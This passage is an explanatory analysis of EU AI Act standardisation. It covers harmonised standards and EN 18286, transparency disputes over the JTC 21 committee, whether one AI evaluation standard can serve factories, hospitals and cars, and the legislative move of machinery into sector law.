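The European Union gives standards the most direct legal effect. Since 1985 its product laws have set broad "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards bodies. According to the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission asks a European standards body for a standard, assesses the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The text then becomes a harmonised standard. A firm that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities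 treat the firm as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A firm can choose another method, but it must then show for itself that it meets those requirements.

### A request, a missed deadline and a new law

The EU AI Act depends on this system. In May 2023, before the Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support it. These are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and their members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, set up in June 2021, missed the Commission's deadline of April 2025.

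In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the scope of the standards and how the standards fitted together. In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC took measures that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional. They asked JTC 21 to let a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then receive for information and final comments. The new target was the last quarter of 2026. This was a reasonable way to save time, but it favoured people who had been able to take part throughout over those who could only comment at the end.

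The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but European Union lawmakers postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Its recitals list the late standards and the late appointment of national authorities among the reasons. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who gets a loan, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already cover, such as medical devices.

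For some products the postponement will last longer than that. A firm that lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A firm that launches chest-scan software in July 2028 could therefore sell it for years under medical device law alone. The rule also gives the firm a reason not to update an ageing model, although the four hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed lost accuracy while nobody changed them. The rule's effect will depend largely on whether authorities treat retraining as a significant change.

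### What the first harmonised standard covers

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, a quality management standard, in July 2026. It became the first harmonised standard under the EU AI Act on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard sets requirements for organisations that provide AI systems and is not specific to any sector (CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026)).

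The presumption it gives covers only Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. The table compares Article 17 with the articles that matter most for a safety claim.

| Article | What the maker of a high-risk system must do | Cited standard in mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life | None |
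| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data | None |
| 14 | Make human oversight possible | None |
| 15 | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | None |
| 17 | Run a quality management system | EN 18286 |

CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) mentions that EN 18286 also addresses risk management, oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. The standard covers these topics as part of how a firm runs its work, so a firm that follows it still gets no presumption that its product meets Article 15.

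The standards for the other four articles were still drafts without legal effect when the Commission cited EN 18286. That standard's public draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), dates from October 2025, about a year before the citation appeared in the Official Journal. If the others take as long, they will have to be public drafts by the end of 2026 to have legal effect when the first high-risk duties begin. Even then, firms would have almost no time to apply them before those duties begin.

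If the drafts fail, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" instead. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so but was considering guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance and codes of practice don't give a presumption of conformity.

The Commission's checklist for judging standards is demanding as written. Requirements must leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests must be reproducible, and the requirements should concern the product's design and properties instead of the maker's competence or resources. Fenton and Neil asked much the same of software standards in 1998. A quality management standard can't fully satisfy the last criterion, because Article 17 itself is about the maker. The Commission's treatment of the standard on accuracy and robustness will show how seriously it takes the checklist.

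That standard matters a lot because harmonised standards can also determine who checks a product. Some EU product laws let a maker that follows them assess its own product instead of going to an outside body, and the 2026 regulation confirms that putting high-risk AI in the product doesn't remove this option. Among the uses the Act itself lists, only biometric systems may need an outside body. If the standard's tests were weak, a poor system could therefore reach the market without an independent check.

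### Who sits on the committee

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests.

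The Commission replied that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. Its evidence is a March 2025 questionnaire whose results are on an internal platform, and the reply gives no response rate. If, for example, 80 of 200 experts had answered and 44 of those came from outside industry, they would be 55 percent of respondents, but the true share of experts from outside industry could be anywhere from 22 to 82 percent. The term "independents" is also unclear, since an independent consultant may have industrial clients.

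The membership list does not name experts' employers, and the committee's code of conduct forbids experts to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. The complaint about industry's dominance and the Commission's answer are therefore equally hard for outsiders to verify.

Counting participants would only partly measure influence, because national bodies cast the formal votes but the wording comes largely from whoever has time to write it. A large company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting for three years, while a charity has to find the money for salary and travel, and usually someone who understands both neural networks and drafting rules.

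EU law recognises four organisations that represent weaker interests, and the Commission funds them. Its grants average €1.37 million a year for ANEC (consumers), €833,000 for ECOS (environmental groups) and €366,000 for ETUC (trade unions). SBS, which represents small firms, received €1.65 million. Together that is about €4.2 million for all their standards work, of which AI is only a part. The Commission says EU funding offsets most of their costs, but reports that they still struggle with long projects, the cost of taking part and a shortage of skills.

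The money has bought some influence. SBS leads the working group that wrote EN 18286 and that is drafting the risk-management standard, and ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS mostly watches. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers. They explain the law to the experts but neither vote nor draft.

The best argument for a large industry presence is that the people who build these systems know which tests are feasible and will have to apply the standard. The Commission adds that its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude AI makers from JTC 21. That is a good reason not to copy those rules, but a weaker reason to keep affiliations secret, because an engineer can declare her employer and still take part.

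### Paywalls and closed drafts

CEN and CENELEC own the copyright in their standards, and national bodies sell the texts. *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), for example, is BSI's British edition of the quality management standard. Until recently, people often had to pay to read rules with legal effect in the EU. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, then asked the Commission for copies of four standards, most of them on toy safety, and it refused. In March 2024 the Court ruled in their favour, finding an overriding public interest in disclosure.

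The Commission accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards, which would include EN 18286 now that it has cited that standard. But it argues that the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas, because these have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) points out that the Court took no position on those documents.

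CEN and CENELEC's internal rules restrict working documents to the bodies cooperating in the work. In their reply, they said that they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. They also pointed to the public enquiry, in which anyone can comment on a finished draft through a national body. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) warns readers that all ongoing projects are confidential.

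The enquiry is a safeguard because a hospital or a patients' group can read the draft and object, but they can't see which stricter options the committee rejected or who argued against those options. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency, though the Ombudsman's requests are not binding (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

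### Choices that measurement can't settle

The secrecy matters more because the committee's questions are not purely technical. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened the European Ombudsman's inquiry, Anjinho noted that the standards bodies have to make discretionary choices about safety and fundamental rights. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius had already argued in 2021, in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, that much of the real rule-making would happen in standardisation.

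Loan scoring can involve such a choice. Suppose a system assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two towns, and 500 would repay in the first town but only 200 in the second. In both towns the system approves 80 percent of the people who would repay and 20 percent of those who wouldn't, so its error rates are the same. In the first town it approves 400 people who would repay and 100 who wouldn't, so 80 percent of its approvals are sound. In the second it approves 160 of each, so only 50 percent of its approvals are sound.

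A committee could define fair lending as equal error rates across groups or as equally reliable approvals. When repayment rates differ between groups and the system makes mistakes, it generally can't achieve both. More data won't settle which definition is right, because the choice affects who is harmed by the mistakes. Safety standards involve similar choices, such as how many false alarms to accept for one fewer missed tumour.

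The Commission argues that elected bodies set the essential requirements and that it checks each standard against them. Member states and the European Parliament can also object after a standard is cited in the Official Journal, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. These controls work best when a standard contradicts the law. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a committee could choose among many levels without contradicting that. It would be safer for the standard to specify how to measure errors and for a public authority to set the acceptable level, because the authority has to defend its choice publicly.

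### Other countries, and whether the texts are converging

The United States has no general equivalent of the EU's presumption of conformity for AI. A 1995 law requires federal agencies to use voluntary standards where practical, and private bodies write most of these standards. Some states go further. Texas, for example, has since January 2026 given firms a legal defence if they substantially follow NIST's framework for managing AI risk or a similar recognised framework. This defence rewards good management, much as EN 18286 does.

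BSI, Britain's standards body, is still a member of CEN and CENELEC, so it adopted EN 18286 as a British Standard. The EU's citation of the standard has no effect in British law, and a British firm would use it mainly to sell in the EU or to satisfy a customer. In China the government can make a national standard compulsory, as it did for the labelling of AI-generated content from September 2025. A firm that ignores such a standard breaks the law, so China doesn't need a presumption of conformity to give it force.

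International and European texts are converging more on vocabulary than on management. CEN and CENELEC have adopted ISO/IEC's standard on AI terms unchanged, but the Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 because the two differ fundamentally in their aims and their idea of risk. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so losing a big customer is a risk. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. The maker of the loan system could therefore hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still not be presumed to comply with Article 17. Much of its paperwork would probably serve both standards, but it would have to redo the risk assessment to cover harm to borrowers.

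## Should one evaluation standard span all sectors?

The EU AI Act originally applied the same requirements to high-risk AI in toys, lifts, medical devices and factory machines. In July 2026, European Union lawmakers took machinery out of that arrangement and kept medical devices in it. That debate was about law, but standards committees also have to decide how much factories, hospitals and cars can share whenever they write a test for AI. The answer depends partly on what would be shared, because an industry can adopt a common way of counting misses much more easily than a common limit on them.

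### What industries could share

Peter Cihon made an early case for international AI standards in *Standards for AI Governance*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that they could spread good practice among laboratories and states and help them trust one another. He was thinking mainly of countries, but a supplier that sells to both carmakers and hospitals has a similar problem in getting both to trust its safety claims.

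One reason to share a standard is that products in different sectors increasingly contain the same model. At the February 2026 panel in India that Digital Watch recorded, Esther Tetruashvily, who leads OpenAI's work on standards, said that standards translate a laboratory's risk management into terms its customers can use. A shared test of the model saves those customers work only if the model's weaknesses remain in their products. Researchers could check this by giving one vision model to a factory supplier and a hospital supplier, letting both retrain it, and testing both versions in dim light. If both versions do badly, one test before retraining would have warned both firms, but if retraining fixes only one of them, each firm has to test its own version.

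Shared methods also make results comparable. Suppose two laboratories analyse the same recordings of 1,000 people entering a robot cell, with 20 pictures of each person. The detector fails on 600 of the 20,000 pictures, but it misses only two people in every picture of them. A laboratory used to scoring pictures reports a miss rate of 3 percent, and one used to scoring entries reports 0.2 percent. Amanda Craig of Microsoft told the same panel that the field needs a common language, and an exercise like this one would show how much it needs one. If laboratories in different industries already reported the same figure, a common standard would add little.

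Some industries are too small to write their own rules. A committee needs roughly as many hours to write a test for a learned component in cable cars as for one in automobiles, though far fewer people ride in cable cars. According to Digital Watch's summary, Etienne Chaponniere of the chip maker Qualcomm argued that open standards let smaller firms manage risk without inventing their own processes. His argument applies at least as well to small industries. In principle, IEC 61508 already allows industries without their own standard to apply it directly. A survey of how many small industries do so, and how often they have to hire a specialist to interpret it, would show whether a general standard is usable without a sector committee's help.

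Supporters can also cite IEC 61508 as proof that a parent standard can serve many industries, although there is little evidence that it made software safer. The standard left each sector to decide how much safety its functions need, so its example supports a shared method better than a shared pass mark.

Chaponniere's comparison with telecoms also weakens the case. He said telecoms firms can't ship products that don't follow the standard, because phones and networks have to work together. AI safety standards tend to arrive after the products. A hospital's detector doesn't need to communicate with a car's, so AI firms mostly lack the commercial pressure that made telecoms firms agree.

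### Why the use matters

The main objection to a single standard is that harm depends on the use, not the model. The amended AI Act reflects this by treating a component as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The same network is a safety component when connected to a robot arm's brake, but not when counting visitors at a trade fair.

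Laboratories measure steel's strength in the same way for bridges and surgical instruments, and each industry then decides how much strength it needs. This approach is harder to apply to a detector because its miss rate changes between settings, while steel's strength stays the same. The disagreement is largely about how much of a learned component's measured performance carries over to a new setting, which people can investigate case by case.

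A second worry is that general standards drift towards process. A committee that has to satisfy carmakers, hospitals and toy firms will struggle to agree on a miss rate, but it can easily agree that firms should keep records. EN 18286, the EU's cross-sector standard on quality management, is an example of this drift. Anyone could check for it in the new cross-sector documents by repeating Fenton and Neil's 1998 count, which separated requirements about the product from requirements about its maker. TS 4213 is an exception, because it applies in any sector but consists largely of ways to measure classifiers. The drift therefore seems to affect requirements more than methods of measurement.

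Buyers may also assume that a general pass covers conditions that were never tested. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 guards against this by not giving a part a final SIL, and ISO's robot committee avoided the term "collaborative robot" for a similar reason. To find out how serious the problem is, a certifier could show purchasing managers a certificate for a detector in a fenced cell and ask whether it covers a hospital corridor. If many said yes, the certifier would need to print the tested conditions on the first page, next to the result.

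Finally, a mistake in a shared standard reaches everyone who uses it. Suppose ten industries each write their own test method, and each method independently has a 10 percent chance of containing a serious error. There is a 65 percent chance that at least one industry gets it wrong, but almost no chance that all ten do. If they share one method with the same chance of error, there is a 10 percent chance that all ten are wrong. On average one industry is wrong in both cases, and a shared method probably attracts more reviewers, which lowers its chance of error. But nobody notices an error that every laboratory repeats, whereas a supplier who tests one detector under two separate methods will notice if the results disagree.

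### One detector in three places

Suppose the firm sells version 3.2 of its detector to three customers. The factory uses it above the robot cell that people seldom enter. A hospital mounts the same camera four metres up in a corridor to stop delivery carts when someone steps in front of them. A carmaker puts the network behind a windscreen to trigger emergency braking.

The robot cell's limit was tolerable injuries divided by unprotected injuries, and the same formula works for all three customers. All the figures in the table are invented, and only the factory's appeared earlier. Each customer here tolerates one serious injury in 100,000 years.

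| Place | Times a year someone is in the way | Share that would cause serious injury without protection | Highest tolerable miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cell | 0.5 | 4 in 100 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Hospital corridor | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| One car | 0.2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 |

The corridor needs the lowest miss rate, even though its carts are slow, because people step in front of them all day. The tolerable injury rate would also vary by sector. If 30 million cars each caused one serious injury in 100,000 years, 300 people a year would be seriously injured, and a road regulator might well reject that. A cross-sector committee could standardise the formula, but any single number it chose for the last column would be too strict for the factory or too lax for the hospital.

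The hospital can still learn something from the factory's test. Suppose the detector misses one upright person in 20,000 and one crouching person in 200. If 1 percent of the people entering a factory cell are crouching, the overall miss rate is about one in 10,000. In the hospital corridor, 85 percent of people might be walking upright, 10 percent sitting or bending, and 5 percent using a wheelchair or walking frame, which the factory never tested. If sitting or bending people are as hard to detect as crouching ones, the detector misses at least 5 people in 10,000, about 50 times the hospital's limit. If it also misses everyone using a wheelchair or walking frame, it misses about 5 people in 100. The hospital can therefore reject the detector as its only safeguard without staging any test entries, and consider carts with a bumper that cuts the power on contact.

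This works only because the firm reported its results by posture. Bad results are also usually more likely than good ones to apply in a new setting. A detector that misses crouching people in one building will probably miss them in another, but success in the first building doesn't prove it will succeed in the second, where the floor may be shinier or the light worse.

The carmaker learns less from the factory's test because its camera is lower, moves, and works outdoors, so even the rate for upright adults doesn't carry over. The factory counted a stop within half a second as a success, but at 50 kilometres an hour a car travels 7 metres in that time. The factory may also never have measured the rate of false alarms, which the carmaker needs because a car that brakes hard for a shadow can be hit from behind.

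| Result from the factory | In the hospital corridor | In the car |
|---|---|---|
| Records of who labelled the training pictures, and how | Carries over | Carries over |
| Time to process one picture | Carries over on the same computer | Carries over on the same computer, with pictures of the same size |
| A known weakness, such as crouching people | Carries over as a warning | Carries over as a warning |
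| Miss rate for upright adults | Needs a check on a sample | Does not carry over |
| Overall miss rate | Does not carry over, because the mix of people differs | Does not carry over |
| Time for the machine to stop | Does not carry over | Does not carry over |

### Common methods, separate limits

Most people who have considered this question favour layers of standards. A horizontal standard, which applies across sectors, defines what counts as a miss, requires results to be reported separately for each condition, and specifies how to state the uncertainty. A sector standard adds the test scenarios, the people who must appear in the test and the acceptable miss rate. The site owner then checks that the tested conditions match the real ones. The National Academies committee found that both cross-cutting and sector-specific problems need new standards and tests, and it called harmonising the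 two kinds essential. It didn't settle which kind should take precedence when they conflict.

A horizontal standard for test methods is hard to separate from sector-specific rules. Counting entries instead of pictures is a choice of method, but it suits a fence, which people cross at a definite moment. A car approaches pedestrians gradually, so its engineers may care most about how far away a person is when first detected. If the horizontal standard allowed only one measure, it would favour whichever industry had the most experts on the committee. A better rule would require every tester to keep the raw results and report at least one common measure, and would let sectors add their own measures.

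Layering also assumes that the general standard comes first, but some of the sector documents for AI came out before it. The road-vehicle specification, ISO/PAS 8800, was published in 2024, while the general one, TS 22440, is still a draft. The committee expects TS 22440 to be a foundation for the standards on general functional safety, road vehicles, machinery and process plants, so the road-vehicle experts may have to revise a specification that firms already use. The committee's examples don't include medicine or aviation.

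In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published a method that shows what a shared layer could look like for a safety argument. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) divides the work on a learned component into six stages and provides a template for part of the safety case at each stage.

1. Take the safety requirements of the whole system and work out which of them the learned component must meet.
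2. Turn those into requirements on the component's performance and robustness.
3. Write requirements for the data, including relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and collect data to match.
4. Train the model and justify the choice of model.
5. Verify it on data that the developers didn't use.
6. Integrate it into the system, and check that it still meets its requirements there.

The hospital and the factory could fill in the same templates. At the first stage, the factory would write that the arm must stop before anyone reaches it, and the hospital that a cart must stop before it touches a patient. At the third stage, the factory would ask for pictures of hooded coats, and the hospital for pictures of wheelchairs. An assessor who had reviewed one argument would know where to look in the other, and could ask why the hospital's data requirements didn't mention wheelchairs.

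AMLAS doesn't set the limit on misses, because it takes the system's safety requirements as an input. The York group later published a companion method, SACE, for the whole system. A firm can also complete every part of the template with weak evidence. Before a committee adopts a template like this for all sectors, it would be worth giving the same completed argument to assessors from the car, medical and machinery industries. If they disagreed about whether the evidence was sufficient, the template would have given them little more than a common format.

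### Machinery leaves, medical devices stay

The EU's dispute was about where to put the layers. The AI Act divides product laws into two groups. Its high-risk requirements apply directly to Section A products, such as toys and medical devices, and this group originally included machinery. For Section B products, such as cars, aircraft and trains, the Act leaves the requirements to the sector's own law, according to Mondaq.

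Germany wanted to move several product groups, from medical devices to toys, into sector law, complaining of overlapping obligations and legal uncertainty. Austria, Denmark, the Netherlands, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain said this would bring deregulation instead of simplification, and four more countries backed them, according to tportal's *Njemačka želi ublažiti AI pravila u EU-u, deset država upozorava na deregulaciju*, a Croatian report that draws on Politico. Brando Benifei, a negotiator for the European Parliament, warned that the move could break up the single framework. Talks collapsed at the end of April. Michael McNamara, another Parliament negotiator, conceded that the shift might lead to deregulation more than simplification, according to the German report *Trilog-Verhandlungen über gelockerte KI-Regeln gescheitert*. A week later the negotiators agreed to move only machinery.

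Industry's case was based on cost. In March the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) argued that overlapping paperwork and assessments could delay certification. Its *Omnibus joint industry letter* (2026) put a small firm's initial costs for a high-risk system at up to €319,000, based on the Commission's analysis, or €600,000 with certification and staff. After the deal, its *AI omnibus* (2026) said the change would save a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicate costs in the first year.

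That last claim looks too high. In the letter, €600,000 was the whole initial cost of compliance, not the duplicated part. The Commission now has to write the same requirements into machinery law, so the manufacturer will still have to meet them. If a fifth of the work was duplicated, the manufacturer would save €120,000. The Act also already allowed firms to combine its checks with their existing risk and quality management, an objection to which DIGITALEUROPE (2026) published a reply in April. As the compromise took shape, VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, favoured the move but said it would rather keep the original rules than accept a halfway solution.

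On the other side, TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's TÜV testing companies, said that machinery makers would face different requirements, procedures and deadlines from everyone else, and therefore more bureaucracy. It also expected the change to delay AI standards for industry, because machinery law doesn't yet provide a legal basis for them. In its March statement, *EU AI Act*, it argued that AI develops much faster than lawmakers can adapt many separate sector laws, and predicted a regulatory vacuum of five to ten years. Its members have a stake in strict rules because they sell testing, just as DIGITALEUROPE's members have a stake in rules that are cheap to follow.

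*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, a Social Europe article from the union confederation ETUC, makes a similar argument about safety. It imagines a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, training data or model was at fault. The article calls the period until August 2028 a gap in protection.

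The move didn't create the gap, because the Act's requirements for AI in medical devices and toys also start on 2 August 2028, the date by which the machinery rules must apply. Machinery workers will be worse off than patients only if the Commission is late or leaves something out. The forklift's missing record should still be required, since the requirements that the Commission must carry over include keeping logs, along with risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring and incident reports. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as relocating the protection. Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers can also rely on those written for the Act. Much of the substance of the horizontal layer therefore survives inside the sector law.

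Some of the Act's rules may not carry over to machinery. The amended Act classifies outside assessors by two kinds of code, one for the product or use and one for the underlying AI technology, so a body assessing a medical device with a neural network has to be competent in both. This applies the layered position to assessors. But the product codes refer to Section A laws, which no longer include machinery, and the scheme isn't on the list of rules to carry over. The Act's duties on organisations that use high-risk AI, such as the factory's owner, aren't on the list either. Neither omission is necessarily dangerous, because machinery law has its own rules for assessors and other laws protect workers, but both are worth checking first when the Commission publishes its draft.

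For medical devices, the Commission may instead limit a specific duty under the Act where a sector law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection doesn't fall. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. For the chest-scan software, it might decide that medical device law already covers risk management but doesn't adequately address whether the training scans represent the patients. The firm would then follow medical device law on risk management and the Act on training data. This is slower than moving a whole industry at once, but it makes the Commission compare the two laws duty by duty, and hospitals and patients' groups can dispute each comparison.
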